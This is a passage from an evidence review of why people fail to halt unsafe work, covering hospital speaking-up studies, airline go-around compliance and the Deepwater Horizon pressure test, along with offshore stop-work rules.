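*Is It Possible to Fix Broken Systems and Processes?*, from the hospital's training arm, Virginia Mason Institute, links the alert system to dramatic increases in safety reporting. This is plausible because each alert is itself a report. Claims about patients' health need more evidence. Relias Media's *Washington Health System Scores High in Safety and Quality* reports that Virginia Mason had earned its 19th consecutive A from the Leapfrog Group, which grades hospitals on safety, and that a leader who had come from the hospital credited twenty years of Toyota methods. But three other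 hospitals in the same merged system also got an A, and that system was only then introducing the methods across its sites. We can't tell how many injuries the alerts prevented without comparing similar hospitals with and without them.

### Michigan's intensive-care nurses

Researchers have studied a programme in Michigan much more thoroughly. It aimed to prevent infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors put into a large vein to deliver drugs. *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* reports that 103 intensive-care units, with 85% of the state's intensive-care beds, completed the programme. Doctors had to follow five steps, such as washing their hands and covering the patient with a full sterile drape. Berlinger and Dietz (2016) note in *Time-out* that the programme also gave nurses the authority to halt an unsafe procedure.

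A nurse who used this authority only had to point out that the doctor had skipped a step on the checklist, which anyone in the room could see. The nurse did not have to estimate the danger. The chance that one missed drape will cause an infection is small and unknown, and a nurse who argued about it with a doctor would probably lose. Nurses had always had ways of nudging doctors, but until the list was agreed, many weren't sure that it was their place or that a given step was worth a confrontation.

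By the end of the programme, infections in the units had fallen sharply, to about 1.4 for every 1,000 days that patients had a line in place. The original study had no comparison group, but Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, summarise later research suggesting that the effect was probably real. In one analysis, deaths in hospital fell more at 95 participating hospitals than at 364 others in the region, although deaths within 30 days did not. In a randomised trial outside Michigan, hospitals that used the programme reduced infections faster than the general trend.

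None of this research measures the separate effect of letting nurses halt a procedure, because nobody compared units that had only the checklist with units where nurses could also halt the procedure. Dixon-Woods and colleagues (2011) attribute the success to several causes, including peer pressure between units, a network through which staff shared what they had learned, and a new view of infections as a solvable problem rather than a fact of life.

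England then tried to copy the programme in more than 200 intensive-care units, and ended with a similar rate of 1.48. But units still waiting to join had improved as fast as those taking part. Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units to find out why the programme had added so little. Of the 17 participating units, one transformed its practices, five strengthened work already under way, and 11 changed little. English hospitals already had the checklists, and many staff associated infection control with harsh government targets. Some suspected that officials would use their data to shame them. Staff may therefore fear a new safety programme because of how managers used the last one.

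### Whether juniors challenge seniors

In 2005 Elaine Bromiley, a healthy British woman, went into hospital for routine surgery and suffered fatal brain damage because her anaesthetists could not get air into her lungs. Nurses in the room knew she needed an emergency opening in her throat but did not manage to challenge the two consultants, who carried on with what they were doing. Cases like this led researchers to stage similar situations and vary how the senior doctor behaved.

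The clearest result comes from Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up*. They taught 55 medical students on a simulator to burn tissue before cutting it, then had each student assist at a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. The surgeon encouraged 28 randomly chosen students with remarks such as "Your opinion is important" and discouraged the other 27 with remarks such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later the surgeon told every student to cut without burning first. The researchers counted students as speaking up only if they questioned the order and did not cut. Of the encouraged students, 23 (82%) spoke up, compared with 8 (30%) of the discouraged students.

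The students had all had the same training and were randomly assigned to a surgeon, so a difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The result doesn't show whether the discouraged students were afraid or thought objecting was pointless, because being told to "save questions for next time" suggests both that the surgeon will rebuke them and that the surgeon won't listen. Conditions were also unusually favourable to speaking up, because the students had just learned a simple rule and could prevent the mistake by not cutting. Most of those whose surgeon had been curt still made the cut.

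*Power and conflict* (Friedman, Hayter, Everett et al., 2015) tested whether a consultant's manner affects how well trainees challenge bad decisions. In a simulated airway emergency, 34 trainee anaesthetists worked with a consultant who made clearly wrong decisions, giving them four opportunities to object. The consultant followed a script that was either strict and dismissive or open and inclusive. Raters scored how effectively each trainee challenged the consultant. The median of the trainees' best scores was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the open one. If the consultant's manner made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With so few trainees, the result is compatible with either a real effect or none.

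The scores were low in both groups, and the researchers concluded that trainees couldn't challenge their seniors effectively however the consultant behaved. The difference between the two tasks may explain some of this. The medical students only had to refuse to do something themselves, while the trainees had to get someone more experienced to change what they were doing during an emergency. Most safety stops are closer to the trainees' task.

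Senior doctors may not realise they have this effect. Berlinger and Dietz cite research showing that surgeons rate their dealings with nurses more favourably than the nurses do. A surgeon who wrongly thinks the team feels free to object may never find out, because staff who don't feel free to object are unlikely to say so.

### Training people to object

Hospitals have mostly responded by training junior staff, and many teach set phrases. One popular script, CUS, escalates from "I'm concerned" to "I'm uncomfortable" to "this is a safety issue". CRICO, which insures Harvard's hospitals against malpractice claims, recommends that each workplace agree on a standard way to communicate concerns, and that leaders accept the language when staff use it. Scripts address the problem of staff hinting at concerns instead of stating them. *Associations of form and function of speaking up in anaesthesia*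 reports that researchers who watched 53 anaesthesia teams at work classed 37% of the instances of speaking up as containing an oblique hint. Hints are easy to miss, as Rockwell's managers found when they told NASA that they could not assure a safe flight.

Results from training are mixed. Raemer and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, tested a 50-minute workshop on 71 fully qualified anaesthetists from five Boston institutions. They randomly assigned 35 to take the workshop before a simulated operation and 36 to take it afterwards. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each gave the participants a reason to object. The workshop made no significant difference to how they responded in any of the three situations. In discussions afterwards, the obstacles they mentioned most often included uncertainty about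 the issue, respect for the other person's experience, and the repercussions they expected, and a script for speaking up does little about any of these.

Other training has had more success. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman, McLuckie et al., 2017) found that anaesthesia trainees who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than trainees who had received only general teamwork training. *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (Chen, Wu, Kang et al., 2023) combined 11 studies and found that training improved nurses' speaking-up behaviour but not their confidence or their attitude to speaking up. By contrast, *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* describes a trial in which new doctors watched videos of senior physicians discussing their own early struggles to speak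 up. The new doctors became more positive about speaking up to seniors but did no better in a practical test.

Chen and colleagues judged that training needed structured content, several teaching methods and enough time, which may explain why a single 50-minute workshop failed. More fundamentally, Taylor and co-authors (2024) argue that challenge scripts have largely failed because they rely on the people with the least authority to be brave, and overlook the leader who makes bravery necessary. The experiment with the curt surgeon supports this argument, because a few sentences from the surgeon changed the students' behaviour more than most training courses have changed anyone's.

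Surgeons leading operations in three Swiss hospitals recently tried pausing at least once in each operation, for 30 to 90 seconds, to explain the current state, the next steps and the possible problems, and to invite questions. *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* (Tschan, Timm-Holzer and colleagues, 2026) compared 206 operations that used these pauses with 165 from before. After each operation, staff rated how freely they could have raised an issue, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings rose by 0.37 points among the technicians who hand over instruments, 0.34 among anaesthesia staff and 0.28 among the nurses and assistants who move around the room. Trainee surgeons' ratings stayed almost the same, at about 6.1.

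These gains are small, and the study had no comparison group over the same period. But unlike training, the pause lets people ask questions without interrupting the surgeon, who has already stopped the work. Trainee surgeons may not have benefited because they were already well informed. They may also have the most to lose by speaking up, since senior surgeons assess them, but the study can't show whether that explains the result.

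A safety pause only works if staff carry it out. Many hospitals require a "time-out" before the first cut, in which the team confirms the patient, the site and the procedure. *Awareness and implementation of the time-out procedure among surgical teams* describes a 2026 survey of surgical staff in Zhongshan, China. Respondents scored 76% on a test of their knowledge of the time-out but carried it out only 45% of the time. The researchers suspected that hierarchy and workload, rather than ignorance, explained the gap.

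### Psychological safety and actual stopping

Psychological safety is the belief that people in a team can ask questions, admit mistakes and raise concerns without being humiliated or punished. Edmondson popularized the term, which is roughly the opposite of anticipated fallout. Researchers measure psychological safety with questionnaires. If a lack of it keeps people from speaking up, staff who score higher should speak up more.

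Recent surveys give this idea only weak support. In *Leader behaviors to improve teamwork during interprofessional rounds in the NICU* (2026), a study of ward rounds for sick newborns, the leader's behaviour explained about 4% of the variation in how psychologically safe staff felt and 3.5% of the variation in how much they said they spoke up. *Courageous leadership and nurses’ speaking-up' behavior* (2026), a survey of nurses in 13 hospitals in Port Said, Egypt, found that nurses with courageous leaders felt safer and spoke up more, but that feeling safe did not significantly explain the link between leadership and speaking up. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* surveyed 771 trainees with clinical experience in Colombia, Mexico and Spain. An encouraging environment predicted frequent speaking up, but psychological safety did not, and more than a third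 of the trainees had kept quiet in a risky situation.

Fear may still matter despite these findings. The studies surveyed people only once and relied on their own accounts of their behaviour, and errors in those accounts tend to make real connections harder to detect. But an organisation that raises its average score on a psychological safety questionnaire has little reason to assume that its staff will now stop dangerous work.

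Asking people what they would do also has a weakness, because it is much easier to tick a box than to contradict a surgeon. Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, gave 1,013 cancer nurses and doctors short descriptions of colleagues' mistakes. Depending on the details, between 74% and 96% said they would speak up to a supervisor who had failed to check a prescription. Only 30% of the medical students with the discouraging surgeon actually spoke up, although the people and situations were too different for a direct comparison. *Trade-offs between voice and silence* reports separate interviews with cancer staff, a third of whom said they feared consequences such as an angry reaction, a reputation for being difficult or a damaged relationship. Several others said that speaking up had achieved nothing in the past.

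*Predictors of likelihood of speaking up about safety concerns* (Lyndon, Sexton and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 125 nurses and doctors in two American labour wards, measuring both whether they recognised danger and how willing they were to speak up. Writers on patient safety often quote its finding that 12% were unlikely to speak up despite seeing a high potential for harm. But that figure represents only 15 people responding to one imaginary case, in which the head of the anaesthesiology department is about to insert a drip with unwashed hands.

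Of all the survey's respondents, 86% rated the potential for harm in that case as medium or higher, but only 36% said they were likely to insist that the department head wash. Perceived harm correlated most strongly with willingness to speak when the careless colleague was a nurse (0.57), less strongly for a junior doctor (0.46) and least for the department head (0.39). Rank therefore kept some people who recognised the danger from objecting. The 15 silent respondents also reported more rudeness and intimidation at work than those who would have spoken.

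Yet across the whole survey, the perceived harm of a situation was the strongest predictor of willingness to speak up. Nurses rated the harm higher than doctors did, at 8.4 against 7.5 on a scale from 2 to 10. Some apparent timidity or arrogance on a ward may be an honest but unnoticed disagreement about risk, which protection from repercussions would not resolve.

Experiments that raise psychological safety and then count stops would help separate these explanations, but they are scarce. A 2026 review, *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections*, describes a Swiss trial that compared simulation training with video training for 85 operating-room staff. Neither raised psychological safety, although the simulation group said they were more willing to speak up. In New Zealand, Weller and Hamill anticipate a randomised trial of a programme based on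 self-reflection (*Creating psychological safety in healthcare teams*). They expect to measure staff members' psychological safety, views of the safety climate and well-being, none of which would show whether anyone stopped an operation.

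## Pilots who continue landings they should abandon

Airlines can count the landings that their pilots should have abandoned, because the aircraft records its speed, height and position all the way down. Hospitals rarely know how many operations somebody should have stopped. Airlines also set the threshold for stopping in advance, in writing. If the aircraft has not settled into a steady descent by a set height, the approach is unstable and the crew must go around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and usually trying again. Most airlines promise not to punish crews for going around, but crews still land from nearly all unstable approaches.

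### The rule and how often crews follow it

In 2000 the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that advises airlines worldwide, published standard criteria for continuing a landing. The aircraft must be on the correct path, with its wheels and flaps set for landing, suitable engine power and all checklists complete. Its speed must be between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it, and it must descend no faster than 1,000 feet a minute. The crew must meet every criterion by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or poor visibility, or by 500 feet in clear conditions. If the aircraft fails any of them below that height, the crew must begin a go-around immediately. An airliner typically descends at about 700 feet a minute, so a crew at 500 feet has roughly 43 seconds before reaching the runway.

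*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports the Foundation's long study of why crews ignore this rule. Between 3.5% and 4% of approaches are unstable, and only about 3% of those end in a go-around. The 3% figure comes largely from conference presentations in 2011 and 2013. It may not describe crews today, though later writers have tended to repeat it, including Albright in *Go-Around Decision-Making*, an article about a 2021 briefing for business-jet pilots. Organisations that tracked how often their own crews abandoned unstable approaches told the Foundation privately that the rate had long stayed at 3–5%, but a couple of airlines said theirs was close to 100%.

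Blajev and Curtis call the problem arguably the greatest threat to flight safety. They report that a go-around could have prevented 83% of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway, and conclude that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents. They get the 54% by applying the 83% to all approach and landing accidents, which make up about 65% of the total. Applying it only to excursions, which make up 33% of the total, would give about 27%. About half of landing excursions followed an approach that was stable until the last few seconds, so going around whenever an approach was unstable at 500 feet would not have prevented them.

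### What pilots said about the landings they continued

The Presage Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,340 commercial pilots online for the Foundation in 2012. *Why Do We Forgo the Go-Around?* (Smith, Jamieson and Curtis, 2013) explains that each pilot recalled a recent unstable approach and answered detailed questions about the minutes before they decided whether to go around. About half the pilots had both gone around and continued an unstable approach in the past five years, and Presage randomly assigned them to recall one or the other. Their answers allow the fairest comparison, because the two groups should contain similar people.

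| Average answer | Pilots recalling a go-around | Pilots recalling a continued landing | Statistically reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the instability as risky or unmanageable (1–6) | 4.20 | 2.36 | Yes |
| Expected the company to support a go-around (1–6) | 5.06 | 4.95 | No |
| Felt fatigued (1–6) | 2.75 | 2.92 | No |
| Felt able to fly a go-around well (1–6) | 5.29 | 5.34 | No |
| Influence of peer or professional pressure to land (1–4) | 1.55 | 1.81 | Yes |
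| Influence of commercial pressure, such as missed connections (1–4) | 1.43 | 1.60 | Yes |
| Influence of company pressure to land (1–4) | 1.27 | 1.25 | No |

Pilots who continued the landing differed from those who went around most, by far, in how dangerous they thought the approach was. They were no more tired and no less sure of their ability to fly a go-around. Across the whole sample, Smith and colleagues found that pilots who had continued felt more pressure from crewmates to land, were less comfortable challenging a colleague, and worried more about losing face by going around.

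Presage could randomly assign which kind of event pilots recalled, but not whether they had abandoned the landing. The approaches that pilots abandoned more often involved wind shear, poor visibility or a runway covered in water or snow, so some of the difference in perceived risk must reflect a real difference in danger. The events had also happened about three years earlier on average, long enough for pilots who went around to conclude that the approach had been alarming and for those who landed safely to conclude that it hadn't.

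### Confidence and fear

Fear of blame from their company explains little of why pilots continue these landings. Only 4% of the pilots assigned to recall a continued landing said their company reprimanded people for going around, while 45% said it did so for landing from an unstable approach. The formal incentives therefore favour going around. Pilots who went around also reported less criticism from their companies afterwards than pilots who landed.

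Pressure from colleagues matters more. A first officer who calls for a go-around is telling a captain, often a much more experienced pilot, that they have flown the approach badly. But peer pressure scored only 1.81 out of 4 as an influence on the decision to continue, compared with 2.68 for the pilots' own experience. Most of the gap seems to reflect confidence that the landing will work. Some of that confidence may come from dread of an awkward go-around, which gives a pilot a reason to see the approach as manageable, and a questionnaire can't separate this from confidence based on experience.

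Pilots learn from experience that these landings usually work. A short-haul pilot who flies 400 approaches a year would have about 15 unstable ones, and in nearly all of them the passengers would notice nothing. Pilots in the survey mostly said that the landings they had continued were normal, and few reported a hard touchdown or trouble controlling the aircraft on the runway. Smith and colleagues call the result normalisation of deviance, Vaughan's term for how NASA came to accept damaged O-rings.

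Yet many of these pilots regretted the decision. Asked whether they should have decided differently, those who had landed averaged 4.15 out of 6, compared with 1.43 for those who had gone around. About 43% said the event had changed their views on flying unstable approaches. They evidently knew they had broken a sensible rule, even though they hadn't felt in much danger at the time.

In the two-threshold model, removing what a pilot personally stands to lose by stopping lowers the pilot's threshold almost to zero, but a pilot who estimates the danger to be even lower will still continue the landing. A written rule is supposed to solve this problem so that the crew doesn't have to estimate the danger, but pilots who trust their own judgment over the rule will estimate it anyway.

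### Whether the criteria are too strict

An aircraft that goes around is still flying, close to the ground and often in busy airspace, whereas a halted assembly line is safe. Pilots also get little practice, since a short-haul pilot goes around once or twice a year and a long-haul pilot once every two or three years. About one in ten go-around reports records a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits, and accidents during go-arounds kill more people on average than other landing accidents. In the model, the cost of stopping, C, therefore now includes the chance of a different accident. Blajev and Curtis accept that crews should go around only when continuing is the greater risk. Continuing may not be riskier than going around when an aircraft is approaching a long, dry runway slightly too fast.

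Hesitation makes a go-around more dangerous. Investigators reviewed 64 go-arounds from 2000 to 2012 and found a delayed decision in 39% of the high-risk cases and 8% of the moderate-risk ones. The cases were not a random sample, but they suggest that crews who intend to follow the go-around rule should do so promptly.

The Foundation's criteria required a crew flying straight in to be stable by 500 feet at the latest, but let a crew circling to land level its wings as late as 300 feet, so pilots could reasonably conclude that 300 feet was safe enough. In an experiment within the survey, pilots said that an aircraft should be on its path by about 800 feet but that they could correct its speed and rate of descent until about 500 feet.

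In 2017 the Foundation proposed new criteria that separate checking the approach from deciding to abandon it. A crew should have the wheels and flaps set by 1,000 feet and be fully stable by 500, but may continue past either height if it can still correct the problem in time. If the aircraft is still unstable at 300 feet, the crew must go around. The proposal is more lenient about when a crew must abandon the approach, but it cuts the permitted excess speed from 20 knots to 10.

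Researchers from NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, tested similar ideas in airline simulators. In *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*, Campbell, Zaal and colleagues required crews to land from unstable approaches and measured where and how hard they touched down. Crews landed about as well from 300 feet as from 500, but clearly worse from 100. This supports 300 feet as the last point for deciding whether to abandon a landing, though the simulated flights had no passengers or schedule. In a related conference paper, Zaal, Campbell and colleagues warn that some weather may call for different limits at that height.

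Pilots were less impressed with a simplified set of criteria. Of the 24 who tried it, 14 found it acceptable and 10 did not. They split 11 to 11 on whether it improved on their airline's rules, and half wanted to change the 300-foot height. In the first experiment, 34 of the 36 pilots had said they were satisfied with their airline's existing criteria. In the larger Presage survey, pilots recalling a continued landing mildly agreed with their company's policy, at 4.24 out of 6, almost the same as the 4.29 among pilots recalling a go-around. Excessive strictness is therefore a weaker explanation than Blajev and Curtis suggest, since pilots also ignore rules they say they accept.

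No threshold is likely to satisfy everyone. Some pilots in the simulators rated the danger of the approaches below 5 out of 20 on average, while others rated the same approaches above 14. Campbell, Zaal and Schroeder found that many pilots were uncomfortable waiting until 300 feet to decide whether to continue the landing.

Moving the threshold would also improve the compliance figures without changing anyone's behaviour, because a crew that is too fast at 500 feet but corrects this by 350 breaks the old rule and obeys the new one. This is still a reason to favour the change, since the remaining violations would be fewer and more serious. Managers could follow up each one, and pilots would have less reason to dismiss the rule as a formality.

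### Managers, flight data and spoken calls

Managers had mostly not been following up. Presage also surveyed airline managers responsible for these policies or for daily flight operations, and analysed answers from 128. Only 32% said they knew how often crews across the industry obeyed the rule. Those who offered a figure guessed 20% on average for the industry and 34% for their own companies. Only 164 of the 880 people who opened the survey finished it, and they were probably more interested in the problem than most.

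A third of managers saw a serious risk. They felt less comfortable than the others about raising it with senior management, and more often lacked the authority to change the policy. Many airlines had also set their flight-data software to flag an approach only when it broke two or more criteria, although under the rule pilots must go around if it breaks even one. Pilots who land slightly too fast and never hear about it learn that their managers will tolerate it.

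Blajev and Curtis want airlines to set targets for compliance and to discuss every unstable landing with the crew without punishing them. They also want the pilot who is not flying to announce "500, stabilized" or "500, not stabilized" on every approach, and to repeat the warning every 50 or 100 feet until the crew fixes the problem or goes around. At present, that pilot usually speaks up only when something is wrong, so silence may mean that all is well, that the pilot missed the problem, or that the pilot is afraid of the captain. The pilot flying would answer the call with "Roger" rather than "Landing", which tends to settle the decision to land too early.

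A routine call should be easier to make than an objection, just as Michigan's nurses could more easily point to a checklist than argue about the risk of infection. A first officer who reads out the same words on every flight isn't accusing anyone. Automatic alerts go further, because a system that announces "Unstable, unstable" gives the warning without anyone having to risk their career. Blajev and Curtis think such systems could be the most effective single measure.

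Little evidence shows that any of this changes behaviour. Among pilots who went around, 56% remembered someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who continued the approach, but crews may also talk more when an approach is plainly bad. The Foundation's reviewers asked it to try the new criteria in normal operations before adopting them. The rates near 100% that some airlines reported suggest that crews can obey the rule, but the published account does not explain how those airlines achieved them.

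South America was home to 35% of the pilots who had only gone around in the past five years, but 2% of those who had only continued their landings. High airports, difficult approaches, airline policy or national culture may explain part of this difference.

### Just culture and confidential reporting

A promise not to punish go-arounds protects pilots who abandon a landing. Airlines also need to hear from pilots who should have abandoned one but did not, and for this they rely on "just culture". European Union law defines this as a culture that does not punish front-line staff for actions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

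The best-known confidential scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report what went wrong, and NASA removes names before sharing the reports. NASA's promise of confidentiality is more convincing than the FAA's would be, because NASA can't take away a pilot's licence. A pilot who reports within ten days can also escape a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of the violation another way. Crews can explain in these reports why they continued a landing, which the recorder data can't show.

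The protection covers only inadvertent violations, and not crimes or accidents. The FAA can still record that the pilot broke a rule, and the waiver does not bind the pilot's employer. Many American airlines therefore run their own schemes, in which the company, the FAA and usually the pilots' union review reports together and prefer retraining to discipline. These schemes also exclude intentional disregard for safety. A pilot who knows that the approach is unstable and lands anyway, which is the most common reason for a missed go-around, has arguably broken the rule on purpose and so may not be protected.

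Punishing that pilot would hardly be fair either. The psychologist James Reason popularised a test of whether another competent person in the same position would probably have done the same. If 97% of crews continue, another crew would almost always have done so too, and an airline that disciplines one crew is punishing it for being caught doing what its colleagues do. To discipline crews fairly, the airline would have to fix any criteria it was not prepared to defend, warn crews, and then enforce the rule for everyone.

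## Stop-work authority on Deepwater Horizon and other worksites

Stop-work authority usually leaves whoever notices a problem to judge when to stop, whereas airlines tell pilots exactly when to abandon a landing. The crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had this authority on 20 April 2010, when oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The blowout killed 11 workers, injured 17 and spilled five million barrels of oil, according to *CSB withdraws Deepwater Horizon worker participation recommendations* (Barab, 2017).

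### Who could stop the job

BP was responsible for the well and leased the rig from Transocean, whose staff did most of the drilling. Of the 126 people on board, 79 worked for Transocean, eight for BP and the rest for other contractors. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, reported in its *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) that BP and Transocean both had programmes that let any employee call a stop.

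After the accident, executives described stop-work authority to Congress in sweeping terms. *Hazard or Hardship* (Hilgert, 2013), a book on the right to refuse unsafe work, quotes their testimony. Lamar McKay, the head of BP America, said that employees "anywhere at any level" could try to halt operations and had a responsibility to do so. Steve Newman, Transocean's chief executive, said that employees could all call "a time out for safety".

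About ten hours before the explosion, workers on the rig argued about safety. Douglas Brown, a rig mechanic, recalled BP's representative "basically saying, 'well, this is how it's going to be'". If Brown's memory is right, workers were willing to disagree aloud, but BP's representative could end the argument. The more important decision came that evening, over a test of the well.

### The pressure test

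The crew had finished drilling and was preparing to leave the well so that BP could return later. Cement at the bottom was supposed to keep oil and gas out. The weight of the drilling mud also held them back, but the crew was about to replace much of it with lighter seawater. First they had to check that the cement would hold without the mud, using a negative-pressure test. In this test, a crew lowers the pressure inside the well, closes it and watches the gauge. If the pressure rises, something is leaking in.

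The Chief Counsel's report to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the presidential inquiry, reconstructs the test. Just before 5 p.m. the crew opened the drill pipe, which ran down into the well, to let the pressure fall to zero. The pressure stuck at 260 pounds per square inch (psi) and climbed to 1,262 psi when they closed the pipe. They then tightened a leaking seal that might have explained the reading. On the next attempt the pressure reached zero, but about 15 barrels of water came out and the pressure rose again, to 773 psi. A simple calculation, which nobody had done, would have predicted three to five barrels. After a third attempt the pressure rose to 1,400 psi, roughly what the gauge would have shown with no cement at the bottom of the well.

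The men in the drilling cabin knew this reading needed an explanation. Jason Anderson, a Transocean supervisor, reportedly said that heavy mud above the seal was pressing down on it and raising the pressure below. He called this a "bladder effect" and said it happened all the time. Dewey Revette, the driller, agreed. Every industry expert the commission's lawyers consulted said no such effect exists. Even if it did, the crew would have removed the extra pressure when they emptied the pipe.

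Don Vidrine, one of BP's two well site leaders, insisted on another test, using a separate pipe called the kill line. The kill line and the drill pipe led into the same well, so they should have shown the same pressure. The kill line stayed at zero for 30 minutes while the drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi. The group accepted the zero reading, but something had probably blocked the kill line, possibly a thick fluid that BP had pumped into the well partly to avoid paying to dispose of it as hazardous waste.

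By industry practice, the final decision belonged to the well site leaders, Vidrine and Bob Kaluza, but Anderson, Revette or anyone else in the crew could have stopped the work. The commission's lawyers concluded that those involved decided as a group, and that their wish for consensus probably obscured who was responsible. At about 8 p.m. the crew moved on to replacing the mud. Nobody had called the engineers in Houston for advice. When one of the engineers called the rig about an hour later, Vidrine said they had had problems with the test but had resolved them.

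### Fear and misreading

*Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (2010), a press report, describes a confidential survey of Deepwater Horizon workers that Transocean commissioned a few weeks before the explosion. Many feared reprisals if they reported mistakes or other problems, and some thought that drilling took priority over reliable equipment. In interviews on four Transocean rigs, nearly 40% of workers said that the company typically investigated past problems only to decide whom to blame.

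Transocean's research also suggested that the crew did not understand some of the dangers. Most frontline workers on Deepwater Horizon said they were comfortable identifying hazards, but their supervisors were less sure and told the company that the crew did not always list the major hazards in its written plans. "They don't know what they don't know," one person said in an internal report that the Chemical Safety Board quotes.

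The survey asked about reporting problems, not about why a crew accepted a gauge reading. The evidence on the test itself points mainly to misreading. Kaluza told BP's investigators that if Anderson had seen the bladder effect so many times, it must be real. A week after the blowout he was still calling the test results "rock solid". He had an obvious interest in defending his decision, but a physically impossible theory was a weak defence. Lee Lambert, a trainee well site leader, asked about the effect, accepted the answer and realised only later that it made no sense. Vidrine, the most persistent doubter, said afterwards that he had talked about the 1,400 psi for so long that the crew found it "humorous". Teasing can wear down a sceptic, but Vidrine had the authority to reject the test without the crew's approval.

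The accounts of that conversation come from three BP employees, all of whom had a reason to attribute the theory to Transocean's crew. Transocean disputes their accounts, and Anderson and Revette died in the explosion. Kaluza and Vidrine declined to speak to the commission's lawyers, who relied on notes from BP's interviews with the two men.

BP staff on the rig did not call shore about the test, more likely because they thought they had an answer than because fear of blame made them reluctant to admit they were confused. No witness described such reluctance, and the staff had called shore about a different problem the day before.

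The companies had also given the men little help in interpreting the test. The final written procedure's only instruction for it was "conduct negative test". Neither company had a standard method, and Transocean did not train its crews to interpret the results. Kaluza admitted that nobody had discussed what to do if the test failed. The commission's lawyers thought the men had assumed from the start that the cement was sound, and had kept testing and explaining the results until they convinced themselves. The Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) also finds evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

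A promise that nobody would suffer for stopping work would probably have made little difference that evening. A written rule that any unexplained rise in pressure meant a failed test might have helped a great deal, because Anderson would have had to argue against the procedure, not just give a plausible explanation.

### The rule of 2013

In April 2013 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulates American offshore drilling, required every operator to have a stop-work programme. Workers who see an imminent danger to people or the environment have the authority and the responsibility to stop the work, "without fear of reprisal". The operator gives someone on each rig or platform "ultimate work authority", and that person decides when work can resume.

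The Chemical Safety Board criticised the rule for creating the kind of programme that BP and Transocean already had at the time of the blowout. It also objected to the word "imminent", because offshore crews rely on several barriers, such as cement and mud, and losing one may not put anybody in immediate danger. The board thought losing a critical barrier should be enough to stop work. Transocean has since gone further, and says on its website that its employees must call a time out if anything does not "look, smell or feel right". The 1,400 psi reading would easily have met that test, since the men spent so long discussing it.

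Making it a duty to stop unsafe work also lets managers blame workers after an accident for failing to stop the job, even if those workers did not understand the danger. The board warned that some workers would protect themselves by trying not to notice hazards. Britain and Norway avoid this by giving powers to safety representatives elected by workers, without making those representatives responsible for stopping the work.

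| Country | Who can act | Who decides when work resumes | Duty to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Any worker who sees an imminent danger | A person whom the operator designates | Yes |
| Britain | Two or more safety representatives alert the manager, who must tell the regulator | The regulator, if it has prohibited the work | No |
| Norway | A safety representative can halt the work | The labour inspectorate | No |

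Under Norwegian law, the representative is also not liable for the company's losses from a halt. Having an outsider decide whether work restarts helps workers who think calling a stop is futile, because the manager who wants to continue can't simply overrule them.

Fear was a clearer problem on another Gulf platform, operated by Black Elk Energy, where an explosion during welding killed three workers in November 2012. Federal investigators reported that fear of losing their jobs had kept workers from stopping the work. All 24 people on board worked for contractors. Fear was not the only cause, because the crew had also failed to monitor properly for flammable gas. The accident happened five months before the new rule, so it can't show whether the rule works.

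Evidence of the rule's effect is thin. The board criticized the rule's wording and the protections it leaves out, but these criticisms do not show whether crews stopped more jobs after 2013. The board had recommended that the regulator strengthen workers' participation and prohibit retaliation, but in November 2017 its members voted 3–1 to withdraw the recommendation. The Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2017) says that everyone agreed that protecting whistleblowers was important, but that the board had probably addressed the recommendation to the wrong body. Rick Engler, the only member who voted to keep it, conceded in his dissent, *Final Statement on Reconsidering R15*, that Congress might have to change the law. In the meantime, offshore workers had very limited protection from retaliation. A regulation that tells them not to fear reprisals does not by itself allow them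 to sue a contractor that dismisses them.

### How crews stop work in practice

Accident investigators see only the occasions when nobody stopped the work. For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) instead held ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that stopping depends on procedures, colleagues and technical conditions as well as a worker's willingness. Some workers feared how others would react, and job security affected whether they spoke up, but people also disagreed about whether a task was dangerous. Formal policies helped because workers could cite them as their reason for stopping. The focus groups can show what workers think matters, but not how often each reason prevents a stop.

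One of those researchers then helped to study the question by observing work at a water company for three months, as reported in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021). Havinga rode along with six repair crews, ten operators in all, as they fixed leaks and burst pipes, and interviewed supervisors and safety staff.

These crews stopped at least one job on more than half of the days Havinga observed, and operators who worked alone handed all or part of almost half their jobs to another crew. They did so because a job needed different tools or more people, would outlast the shift, or would cut off customers' water at dinner time. New operators learned when to hand over a job as part of learning the trade. Operators saw handing over a job as finding the best way to get the work done rather than as a safety decision.

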